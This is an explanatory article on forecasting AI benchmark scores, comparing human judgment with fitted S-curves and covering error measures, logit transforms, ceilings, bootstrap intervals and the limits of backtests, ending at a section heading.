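# Statistical extrapolation and human judgment in forecasting AI benchmark scores

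## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a system's benchmark score is the share of tasks it solves. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and many people use them to track how fast AI systems improve. Some forecasters predict future scores by judgment, in surveys and forecasting tournaments. Others apply a statistical rule, usually a line or curve fitted to past scores. Comparing the two methods requires defining what is being forecast and how to measure the forecast's error.

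For example, at the end of 2024 AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from real issue reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends and reviewed the survey afterwards, the best score was 55.0% when the survey began, and OpenAI's model o3 soon raised it to 71.7%. The median respondent expected 88%, but the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

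### Three different tasks

The survey question concerns the frontier score, the best score that any system has reached by a given date. The rules defined "system" broadly. A prediction market that copied the question, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?*, allows any AI system under "realistic deployment constraints", including tools and supporting software. So the forecaster has to guess which models will come out in time, how capable they will be, and how hard someone will work to get a good score out of them.

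That last item, known as elicitation, can change a score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with a few plain tools and got about 33%. The best public result with the same model was 62.2%.

Predicting the score of one particular upcoming model is a different task. A developer planning a training run knows roughly how much computing power it will use and wants to predict the finished model's score. Rival models and release dates don't matter for this. Pimpale and colleagues point out that most earlier statistical work predicted average performance in this sense, whereas they tried to predict the frontier. The frontier is the maximum over many models and many attempts, so a good forecast for a typical new model will usually be below it.

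A forecaster can also estimate an existing model's score on a test that nobody has run it on, or whose result nobody has published. This doesn't require predicting future progress. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which only 23.3% of the cells held a score, and estimated missing cells from the filled ones. Their typical error was 4.6 percentage points. Comparing this with the survey's miss of 7.1 points doesn't show that the statistical method is better, because the survey respondents were predicting scores a year ahead.

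### People, crowds and rules

A judgmental forecast is one a person makes by weighing the evidence without a fixed procedure. The person may well have looked at a trend line but does not have to follow it. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, recorded her answers to the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, graded them a year later, and found that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark. She had answered about a week before OpenAI announced o3, so she started from lower scores than people who answered in January.

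The median is the usual summary of a group's forecasts. Half the answers lie above it and half below, and a few extreme answers barely move it. The median still depends on who answers and when. AI Digest reached most of the survey's 421 respondents through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior (73% claimed some experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less). Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. In February 2025, ten people answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus (*What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?*), and their median was 94.2%, well above the survey's.

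Some studies separate experts from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute included both groups in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Its summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, describes domain experts as people with subject-matter expertise and superforecasters as those with proven forecasting track records. The early research gave the name "superforecaster" to the top 2% of forecasters by Brier score, a measure explained below, according to Schuler, Murmann, Beisemann and colleagues in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. A superforecaster therefore has a record on short-range questions, mostly outside AI, and may know little about language models.

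A mechanical baseline is a forecast made by a rule fixed in advance, with no case-by-case judgment. The simplest is the no-change baseline, which predicts that the latest known score will still stand on the resolution date. Surprisingly few participants beat it in a 2024 business forecasting competition, according to the practitioners' journal *Foresight*. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either a no-change rule or a simple trend extrapolation. It attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

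A frontier score is a record, so it can rise but cannot fall as long as the test stays the same. The error of the no-change baseline therefore equals the amount of progress, which is large over a year of fast improvement and small over a few quiet months. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in the spring of 2025, predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5.

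The no-change baseline also depends on its start date. Starting from 55.0%, it misses the end-of-2025 score by 25.9 points, while the survey median misses by 7.1. Starting from o3's 71.7%, it misses by 9.2 points, so the median's advantage is much smaller. The fair starting point is unclear from the survey, because AI Digest updated the reference numbers several weeks after the survey opened and some respondents were still using the old one.

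### Measuring the miss

The plainest measure is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome with the sign dropped. For scores it comes in percentage points: a forecast of 88% against an outcome of 80.9% is off by 7.1 points, and so is a forecast of 73.8%. (Points are not percent. Going from 50% to 55% is a rise of 5 points and of 10 percent.)

With several forecasts to grade, someone has to combine the errors. Three ways of doing so are common:

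- the mean absolute error, which is the ordinary average;
- the median absolute error, which is the middle value when the errors stand in order of size;
- the root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that large misses weigh more.

For n forecasts f and outcomes s,

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ (fᵢ − sᵢ)² ]

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, each predict scores on five benchmarks. Ann is off by 6 points every time, while Ben is usually very close but badly wrong once.

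| | Absolute errors (points) | Mean | Median | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Ben | 1, 2, 2, 3, 20 | 5.6 | 2 | 9.1 |

Ben is slightly better on the mean, three times better on the median, and clearly worse on RMSE. Which measure to trust depends on the purpose. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer medians because a few large misses would otherwise dominate the result. That is sensible for estimating roughly where a model stands, but large misses are the cases that matter when forecasts are meant to warn of sudden jumps. The median doesn't reflect the size of those misses, so Ben's would still be 2 if his error of 20 had been 50.

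The error measure also affects which number a forecaster should report. A forecaster who has a range of possible scores in mind should report the median to minimise expected absolute error, or the mean to minimise expected squared error. The two differ when the range is lopsided, as it often is for a score near its ceiling. An example in R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) compares two constant forecasts on the same 50 observations, one of zero and one of the past average. The zero forecast has a lower mean absolute error (12.4 against 15.4) but a higher mean squared error (418 against 265). The choice of measure matters for statistical methods too, because each is fitted to minimise a particular error. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticises studies that fit their own method to absolute error and the competing methods to squared error, then compare them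 all on absolute error.

All of this treats a forecast as a single number. Many forecasters give probabilities instead, and it is natural to judge them by the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose Ann's best guess is 87%. She is nearly certain of it and gives a 5% probability to a score between 80% and 85%. Ben's best guess is 74%, but he is very unsure and gives a 14% probability to the same range. If the score is 81%, Ann has the smaller error (6 points against 7), but Ben gave almost three times as much probability to the range containing the score.

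The two standard scores for such probabilities are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines both for yes-or-no questions. If p is the probability given to "yes", and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, the Brier score is (p − y)², where lower is better, and the logarithmic score is y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p), where higher is better. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave a 21.4% probability to the result that AI systems reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and superforecasters gave it 9.3%. If these are treated as forecasts on a yes-or-no question, the experts have a Brier score of about 0.62 and a logarithmic score of about −1.54, and the superforecasters have scores of about 0.82 and −2.38.

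The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster thought nearly impossible. A forecaster who gave it 1% and one who gave it 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Averaging Brier scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125. One who knows nothing special about the rare events but does moderately well on the coin flips averages about 0.10, which is a better score. This is a problem for forecasts of AI milestones, because the surprising ones are often those people most wanted to know about.

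Forecasters can also give a range. Someone whose 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time is well calibrated. In the AI Digest survey, 87.0% of the 146 valid intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the result, compared with 70.0% of 130 for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. I would not read much into either figure, because every interval for a benchmark was checked against the same outcome, so the successes and failures are not independent.

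### Why five points are not always five points

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 5 percentage points equal 25 tasks. A system that improves from 50% to 55% solves a tenth of the 250 tasks it had left, while one that improves from 90% to 95% solves half of its remaining 50. Relative to the tasks left unsolved, forecasting 90% when the score is 95% is therefore a much larger error than forecasting 50% when the score is 55%.

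The logit puts a number on this. For a score p, written as a fraction, it is

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

that is, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. It is 0 at 50%, grows without limit as the score nears 100%, and falls without limit as the score nears 0. From 50% to 55% the logit rises by 0.20; from 90% to 95% it rises by 0.75. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use it because models bunch together near the top of easy benchmarks and near the bottom of hard ones, and the logit spreads them apart again. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% have no finite logit, so they first move such values slightly inward.

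Which forecast scores better can depend on whether errors are measured in percentage points or logits. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey median was off by 7.1 points and the no-change forecast from o3's score by 9.2. In logits, the median was off by 0.55 and the no-change forecast by 0.51, so the no-change forecast was slightly better. Neither scale is the correct one. The logit scale assumes that 100% is attainable, so it exaggerates differences near the top if some tasks are faulty. Still, the median's lead in points is weak evidence that it was the better forecast, because the lead disappears in logits.

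### Backtests and registered forecasts

A registered forecast is recorded before the outcome is known. In a backtest, a researcher fits a method to data up to some past date and checks the result against later data that already exist. Paleka and colleagues call live questions the gold standard, but explain that people use backtests because a live test can take months or years, while a backtest gives an answer the same day. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested AI forecasters only on questions that had no known answer when the forecasts were submitted.

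In a backtest, the researcher already knows the outcome, which can influence how they fit the curve. They must choose where the data should start, whether to use all models or only the record-holders, what ceiling to assume, and which shape of curve to try. Someone who saw scores level off at 90%, for example, will find a ceiling of 90% reasonable. Such choices can make the method look better than it is, even when the researcher is honest.

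Trying several methods adds to the problem. Pimpale and colleagues compared six procedures on 38 models and six benchmarks, and the lowest of the six errors is probably partly due to luck. They also acknowledge that some of their test windows lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year out. They then used one of the procedures to forecast scores for January 2026. This was a registered forecast, and it deserves more weight than the backtest.

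The selection of questions can also bias a score. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A backtest in 2025 that keeps only resolved questions can include this one only because the answer is no, since a yes was impossible before 2026. A similar problem arises when a researcher tests how well a curve predicts the date on which benchmark scores pass 90%. The test can use only benchmarks that have already passed 90%, which excludes those on which scores stalled and those that developers stopped reporting. Scores on the remaining benchmarks rose in a fairly orderly way, so fitted curves will look good on them.

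Registered forecasts have their own weaknesses. Results on five benchmarks in one year are not independent, because the same few models set the records on all of them. A forecaster who guessed right about one broad trend, such as continued improvement in models trained to reason at length, would look good on every question. If hundreds of people register forecasts, whoever scores best will have done so partly by chance.

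In a fair comparison of judgment and rules, a person and a rule would answer the same question on the same day from the same known scores, with the rule chosen beforehand. Very few questions have come close to this. The 2022 tournament compared people with simple algorithms, but its 38 resolved questions covered renewable energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons as well as AI. The SWE-bench question has forecasts from both a survey and a fitted curve, but the survey began in 2024, before o3 arrived, and the curve appeared in February 2025, after o3 arrived.

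## How a curve is fitted to past benchmark scores

The fitted curve of February 2025 came from an extended version of a procedure that a forecaster can carry out in a spreadsheet. The forecaster lists past scores with their dates, keeps those that set a record, converts them to logits and fits a straight line. The forecaster then extends the line to the resolution date, converts the result back into a score and estimates how far off that score might be. Each step involves choices, some of which matter much more than others.

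### Choosing the scores

The list should note the harness behind each score, meaning the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages its attempts. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Someone who plotted both scores would see very fast progress even though the model was the same.

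Most forecasts are about the frontier score, so the forecaster drops every score that wasn't a record. Pimpale and colleagues keep a model if no earlier model scored higher. When they use training compute (the amount of computation used to train a model) instead of the date, they keep a model if no model trained with less compute scored higher. The two rules can select different models.

The record score jumps when a better system comes out and stays flat until the next one does, so a line fitted only to the record-setting releases is somewhat above the actual record on most days. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore also fits curves to daily data, in which each record carries forward until a higher score replaces it. Another version draws straight lines between successive records, so that a period with many small releases doesn't look like faster progress.

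A record can also be partly luck. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of models that anyone can download and found outliers in every model family. They estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with the same training compute exceed, instead of the maximum. This works well with thousands of models, but there are never that many at the frontier.

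### From a straight line to an S-curve

A rising straight line through raw scores passes 100% sooner or later. If the record is 40% and goes up by 3 points a month, the line reaches 100% after 20 months and 106% after 22. Logits have no upper limit, so a line in logits can rise forever while the score it stands for only creeps closer to the top. Converted back into scores, the line becomes an S-curve:

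y = L · σ(ax + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y is the score and x is the date or the logarithm of training compute. The function σ undoes the logit and turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The remaining letters are the parameters:

- L is the ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice. Forecasters often just set it to 1, meaning 100%.
- a is the speed of progress. When x increases by one unit, the ratio of solved tasks to those still within reach grows by a factor of e^a. The curve is steepest in the middle, where it climbs by about aL/4 per unit.
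- b shifts the curve left or right. The score is at half its ceiling when x = −b/a.

If the ceiling L is known, the forecaster can divide every score y by L, take logits and fit a straight line, because logit(y/L) = ax + b.

Some benchmarks also need a floor, since a model guessing among four answers gets about 25% right. For a benchmark with a guessing rate and a limited maximum score, Epoch AI replaced each raw score p with (p − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate) and counted any score below the guessing rate as zero.

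Besides the need to stay below 100%, the relationship between score and capability is a reason to expect an S-shape. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a model's score rises roughly linearly with its capability, unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for it, when the score stays near 100% or 0%. Smoothing the two corners where the line flattens gives an S-curve. The curve is steep if the tasks are about equally difficult and gradual if they range from trivial to very hard.

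This makes the S-shape plausible as a function of capability. The straight line in logits also requires capability itself to grow steadily, which doesn't follow. Chances of 50%, 73% and 88% of beating someone on a maths test are equally spaced in logits, but the essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* warns that they needn't be equal steps in maths ability.

The line also depends on how the fitting procedure treats scores near the top and bottom, where converting them to logits magnifies small measurement errors. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, ran into a similar problem. It estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time, by fitting an S-curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

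According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks. The S-curve implies that such failures almost never happen, so the fitted curve became flatter to accommodate them. When METR changed the data to show the model passing every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Minimising squared errors in the success rates reduces this sensitivity, because an error near 100% then counts no more than an equal error near 50%.

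### Estimating the ceiling

If L is unknown, software can estimate it along with a and b. This works badly when all the scores are low. Far below the midpoint σ(t) is almost equal to e^t, so the formula becomes

y ≈ L · e^(ax + b) = e^(ax + b + ln L)

L and b now appear only in the sum b + ln L, so halving the ceiling L and raising b by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives nearly the same curve. The table compares two such curves, both with a = 1. One unit of time could be half a year.

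| Time | Score with a ceiling of 100% | Score with a ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 48.8% |

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the two curves differ by a single task at time −3, but by time 3 one forecast is almost twice the other. Someone who has only the early scores can't choose between the curves, however carefully they fit them.

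METR fitted an S-curve to its data on the growth of time horizons and found that the inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was far in the future. But in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models from the same data and put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025. When they used separate S-curves for basic ability and reasoning, the inflection point for reasoning came on 6 June 2026. They gave these dates to show how fragile existing forecasts of exponential growth are, not as forecasts of their own.

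I think they succeeded in that, but the single S-curve fits later results poorly. A curve of this form can at most double after its inflection point. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and the curve could reach that only if models had already managed about six hours in June 2025. None had come close. METR's estimate is very uncertain, though, and drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks.

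Sometimes a forecaster can work out a ceiling from the benchmark itself. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research problems where a score of 1 matches human experts and a good solution can score higher. Pimpale and colleagues averaged the highest scores that the benchmark's creators thought achievable on each problem and set L to 1.67. Epoch AI did the same with the maximums listed in the AI Digest survey and got 1.82.

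### Attaching an interval

The usual way to get an interval is the bootstrap. Suppose there are 12 record scores. A computer draws 12 scores from the list at random, returning each to the list before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the curve to this sample, saves the forecast and repeats the process. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the forecasts serves as a 95% interval.

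Pimpale and colleagues used 10,000 rounds to estimate when AI agents would match the human experts on RE-Bench. Their best guess was around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The late side is much longer than the early side, and they found this lopsidedness on their other benchmarks too. For a single S-curve it is easy to see why. The curve reaches a target score T at

x = (logit(T/L) − b) / a

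and if a sample happens to produce a very small slope a, dividing by it pushes the date far into the future.

The ordinary bootstrap treats the scores as independent, but record scores from the same few developers are not. METR partly corrects for this in its own data by resampling whole families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, and then individual attempts. More data also help. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks by a third, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

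A bigger problem is that every round of the bootstrap uses the same kind of curve. If the forecaster fixed the ceiling at 100%, all 10,000 curves have that ceiling, and the interval won't reflect the possibility that the true ceiling is 90%.

### Two data points for SWE-bench Verified

How much this matters is easiest to see with very little data. What follows is the author's own arithmetic and not a published forecast.

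In August 2024, OpenAI reported 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-4o with the best open-source harness it tried. About four months later, a coding agent that Amazon (2024) advertised as top of the leaderboard held the record at 55.0%. OpenAI's o3 then raised it to 71.7%. The task is to forecast the record one year ahead.

The logits of 33.2% and 55.0% are −0.70 and 0.20, a gain of 0.90 in four months. Twelve more months at the same pace add 2.70, which brings the logit to 2.90, and σ(2.90) is about 95%. If o3 supplies the second point, its logit is 0.93. The gain is then 1.63 in four months, and the line ends at 5.82, or 99.7%. (Straight lines in raw points would have given 120% and 187%.)

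With a ceiling of 90%, the forecaster divides each score by 0.9 before taking logits and multiplies by 0.9 at the end.

| Latest record used | Forecast, ceiling 100% | Forecast, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 55.0% (Amazon's agent) | 95% | 87% |
| 71.7% (o3) | 99.7% | 90% |

The outcome was 80.9%, so all four forecasts were too high. The closest, which left out o3, missed by about 6 points. The forecasts that included o3 did worse, even though its score was the most recent information available. That score was a sudden jump, and the fitted line extended that pace for another year.

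When a line is drawn through only two points, the latest score strongly affects the forecast because it sets the starting level and also affects the slope. If z₁ and z₂ are the two logits, the forecast is z₂ + 3(z₂ − z₁), or 4z₂ − 3z₁, so a change of 0.1 in the latest logit changes the forecast by 0.4. Fitting the line to more points would reduce this effect, though the points at the end of the series always affect the slope most.

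The choice of first point also affects the result. AWS's *Reinventing the Amazon Q Developer agent for software development* reports that an earlier version of Amazon's agent scored 38.8% in 2024 and led the leaderboard for four weeks. If that score replaces OpenAI's 33.2% as the August point, the 95% in the table becomes 90%.

The fitting technique makes less difference. With two points, least squares and maximum likelihood both give the straight line through them. Replacing σ with the cumulative normal curve, another common S-shape, changes the forecast from 95% to 96%. A curve that approaches 100% very slowly changes it more. The Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives METR tried, gives 87%, the same as lowering the ceiling to 90%, because both changes slow the curve near the top. So the forecast depends mainly on the latest score and on what the forecaster assumes about the top of the scale.

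The 90% ceiling may have been too high, because faulty test items can hold scores down. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports many such items among the problems that models often failed. Epoch AI found that the models it had run had collectively solved 87% of the problems. Lowering the ceiling to 87% reduces the forecast without o3 to 85%. But Epoch AI published that figure only after the forecast year was over, so no forecaster could have used it.

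The bootstrap is also useless with only two scores, because half of the random samples would contain the same score twice, and one point doesn't determine a line.

### Date or compute

The example used the date as its input. A release date has no inherent effect on a model's score, but Pimpale and colleagues speculate that it works as an input because it reflects both better algorithms and larger training runs. It also reflects better data, better harnesses and anything else that improves over time. The date is convenient because nobody has to predict it. However, a line fitted to dates can't show which of these causes produced the progress, and it would keep rising as before if a chip shortage stopped training runs from growing.

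Compute is a more plausible cause, since larger training runs generally produce better models when developers keep the rest of the recipe the same. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a fit in which the logit of a model's error rate is a straight line in the logarithm of its training compute. Each model family has its own line, because families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. A single line through all families mixes the effect of compute with the effect of better methods, since newer models usually use more compute and better methods.

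A fitted line can also go out of date as methods improve. Zhang and colleagues found that the score attainable with a given amount of training compute kept rising from one period to the next on difficult mathematics problems, but was fairly stable on four of their six benchmarks.

Training compute is hard to use in practice because developers no longer publish it for most leading models. Even a correct figure usually covers only the initial training run, leaving out post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant) and the computation a model uses while answering. Pimpale and colleagues give this omission as one reason their forecasts might be too low, because models like o1 gain much of their ability by reasoning at length before they answer.

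Forecasting scores from compute also requires forecasting compute. If the compute of leading models doubles every nine months, a rate that Pimpale and colleagues cite from earlier research, its base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.4 a year. Log compute then follows a straight line over time, so a curve that fits scores perfectly against log compute gives the same forecast as one that fits them perfectly against date. Compute is the better input only if its growth changes pace and the forecaster anticipates the change.

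### Comparing shapes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the S-curve is the right shape by comparing it with a constant, a step function and a flexible spline. They fitted each curve to scores from one period and checked it on models from the next, aiming for 98% of the new models to fall on or below the curve. The actual share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve, 2.4 for the spline and 3.6 for the constant. They tested each curve only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, so the comparison doesn't show how well the S-curve extrapolates.

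Measures of general ability have no ceiling of 100%, so more curve shapes are possible. Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures of progress, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date. It fitted each shape to early data and checked its predictions over the next six months, a period chosen beforehand. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best on three of the four measures. Several accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

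A reanalysis called *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results: a straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four have a Brier score of 0.067 on the individual tasks, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches a time horizon of one month, while the other three eventually do. Adding METR's older models changed little. When several shapes fit past data equally well, forecasters have to use judgment to choose one, even if a computer then fits the curve.

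### Fixing the choices in advance

A fitted line counts as a mechanical baseline only if the forecaster writes down the choices behind it before the outcome is known. One choice is the window, or how far back the data go. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general capability grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A straight line that gives equal weight to the two years before that date and the two years after it would be only about three-quarters as steep as the recent trend.

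The forecaster also has to decide which systems qualify. In December 2024, o3 had been announced but customers couldn't yet use it, and including it moved the forecast from 95% to 99.7%. The forecaster should specify the source of the scores too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results on 484 of the 500 problems, using a harness that Epoch AI upgraded significantly in February 2026. Combining these results with scores announced by developers could produce a jump that doesn't reflect any improvement in the models.

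The rule should specify a ceiling, L. If a model scores above it, y/L is greater than 1 and has no logit, so the rule should also specify either a replacement ceiling or that the forecaster will drop the method. For example, the rule might use all records on the official leaderboard from the past 18 months, exclude unreleased models, set the ceiling at 95%, fit the logits by least squares, and raise the ceiling to 100% if any score passes 95%. Other numbers would be just as defensible, as long as nobody changes them later.

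In the SWE-bench Verified example, two options for the first score, two for the latest and two for the ceiling give eight forecasts, ranging from 84% to 99.7%. Someone who chose among them after the actual score was known could report the 84% forecast and claim to have missed by only 3 points.

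## Backtests of fits to release date, compute and general ability

Pimpale and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which choices behind a fitted line have worked on past data. They compared six ways to predict a model's benchmark score from public facts about the model. Two predict the score directly from the release date or training compute. The other four first predict a measure of general ability and then convert it into a score.

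The data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It covers six benchmarks: IFEval (following exact instructions), BBH (difficult reasoning puzzles), MATH Lvl 5 (hard competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects). The 38 models came out between March 2023 and September 2024.

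Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date and split them into four parts of about equal size. They fitted each route to the first part and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth.

### The two-step forecast

The direct routes use the S-curve from the previous section with a ceiling of 100%, y = σ(ax + b). A two-step forecast replaces it with two equations:

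z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here x is the release date or the logarithm of training compute, z is general ability and y is the benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first equation only to frontier models, because they wanted to forecast the frontier. They fitted the second to all models, assuming that a frontier model and any other model with the same ability would score about the same.

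The backtests used two measures of general ability. One was the first principal component, a weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two models. A model's rating rises when users prefer its answer. The rating has no upper limit, but it is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

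Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = σ(ecx + ed + f)

which is the direct S-curve again, with a = ec and b = ed + f. So the second step doesn't change the shape of the forecast, only the data that determine it. The direct route has to estimate a and b from the few models that set a record on one benchmark. The two-step route estimates the trend in ability from several benchmarks or thousands of votes, and it uses every model to estimate how ability translates into a score.

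### The two error tables

Pimpale and colleagues first tested the second equation alone, predicting a new model's benchmark scores from its known ability, compute or release date. When they used the principal component, they computed it without the target benchmark. The errors are root mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is one percentage point.

| What is known about the model | Error, all models |
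|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.068 |
| Chatbot Arena Elo | 0.080 |
| Log compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

The top two rows show how well one can guess a missing score for a model that already exists. They aren't forecasts of future models, because nobody can compute a model's principal component before running it on the other benchmarks, or its Elo rating before people have voted on its answers.

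The second test covered the full route from date or compute to score, and counted errors only on frontier models.

| Route to the score | Starting from date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |

Release date was the worst measure in the first test, yet the two best routes in the second both start from it. (On its own it was still slightly worse than compute.)

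The difference comes mostly from which models are included. Developers release large and small models at the same time, and release dates don't distinguish between them. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.2 1B came out within days of each other in September 2024 and scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro. A curve based on dates gives both nearly the same forecast, so its two errors must add up to about 39 points. Compute, Elo and the principal component all distinguish the two models. More recent data show the same weakness. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a curve fitted to release dates explains about half of the variation among models in the main factor behind their benchmark scores.

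The second test leaves out Llama 3.2 1B and other models that set no record. Among the frontier models, both measures of ability rose almost linearly with time. Release date also reflects improvements in method that compute doesn't measure. For example, Llama 3 8B came out nine months after Llama 2 70B and scored 36% on MMLU-Pro, compared with the older model's 24%, although it took slightly less compute to train, as estimated from parameter count and the amount of training text.

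The error of 0.197 for compute through Elo is large, and a single weak model may be partly responsible. Dolly 2.0 had an Elo rating of 822, almost 200 points below the next-lowest model in the first training window. It also used the least compute in that window, so it automatically counted as a frontier model. Such a low point at the left end makes the line from compute to Elo too steep. The line from date to Elo excludes Dolly because the higher-rated Vicuna had come out earlier.

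Release dates are also easier to find than estimates of training compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined the public record for 62 selected systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026. All 35 open systems had an estimate. Forecasters who fit curves to compute therefore have good data mainly on open models, which are not always the ones setting records. Pimpale and colleagues used date and Elo in their forecasts for 2026 because nearly all leading models had an Elo rating, but many lacked some of the benchmark scores needed for the principal component.

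### How much the six-route backtest can show

The errors in the second table are calculated from very few scores. In Pimpale and colleagues' list of scores, only nine of the 38 models set a record on MMLU-Pro when they came out, and only four of those came out after the first training window. The difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be due to chance. The columns may also cover different models, since a model can be on the frontier by date but not by compute.

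The scoring rule also favours curves that predict progress. If a test window contained no frontier models, Pimpale and colleagues ignored it. On MuSR, DeepSeek LLM 67B reached 51% in January 2024 and none of the later models beat it. A curve based on release dates that predicted steady improvement through September would have been wrong, but those months didn't count towards its error.

They also didn't report a no-change baseline, though it is possible to estimate one from their list, using the record at the start of each test window. On MMLU-Pro the four later records exceed this forecast by 2 to 9 points. On MATH Lvl 5 the no-change forecast does much worse, missing Llama 3 70B by 18 points and Qwen2 72B by 31. Across all six benchmarks its error is about 0.07 if one averages the windows and about 0.11 if one pools the individual records. (The list gives rounded scores, so these figures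 are approximate.)

The best route's error of 0.082 lies between these two figures, so I don't think the backtest shows that any of the six routes beats the no-change baseline. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the baseline, because it leaves out windows in which no record was set, where a forecast of no change would have been exactly right. The backtest does support the narrower claim that going through a measure of ability probably helps when forecasting from release date.

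Some of the scores look wrong. Qwen2.5 72B has the highest Elo rating on the list but a recorded score of 1% on MATH Lvl 5, while its predecessor, Qwen2 72B, has 38%. The cause is more likely a grading or formatting problem than a loss of mathematical ability. Gemma 2 27B, another highly rated model, also has 1%. Such scores inflate the errors of Elo and the principal component in the first table, because these models are strong and rank high on both measures.

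Every model on the list is open, none was released after September 2024, and almost all predate the widespread use of training for long reasoning. The backtest therefore covers a year and a half of fairly uniform progress on one leaderboard, with no change of method as large as the later shift to that training.

### Why random hold-outs look better

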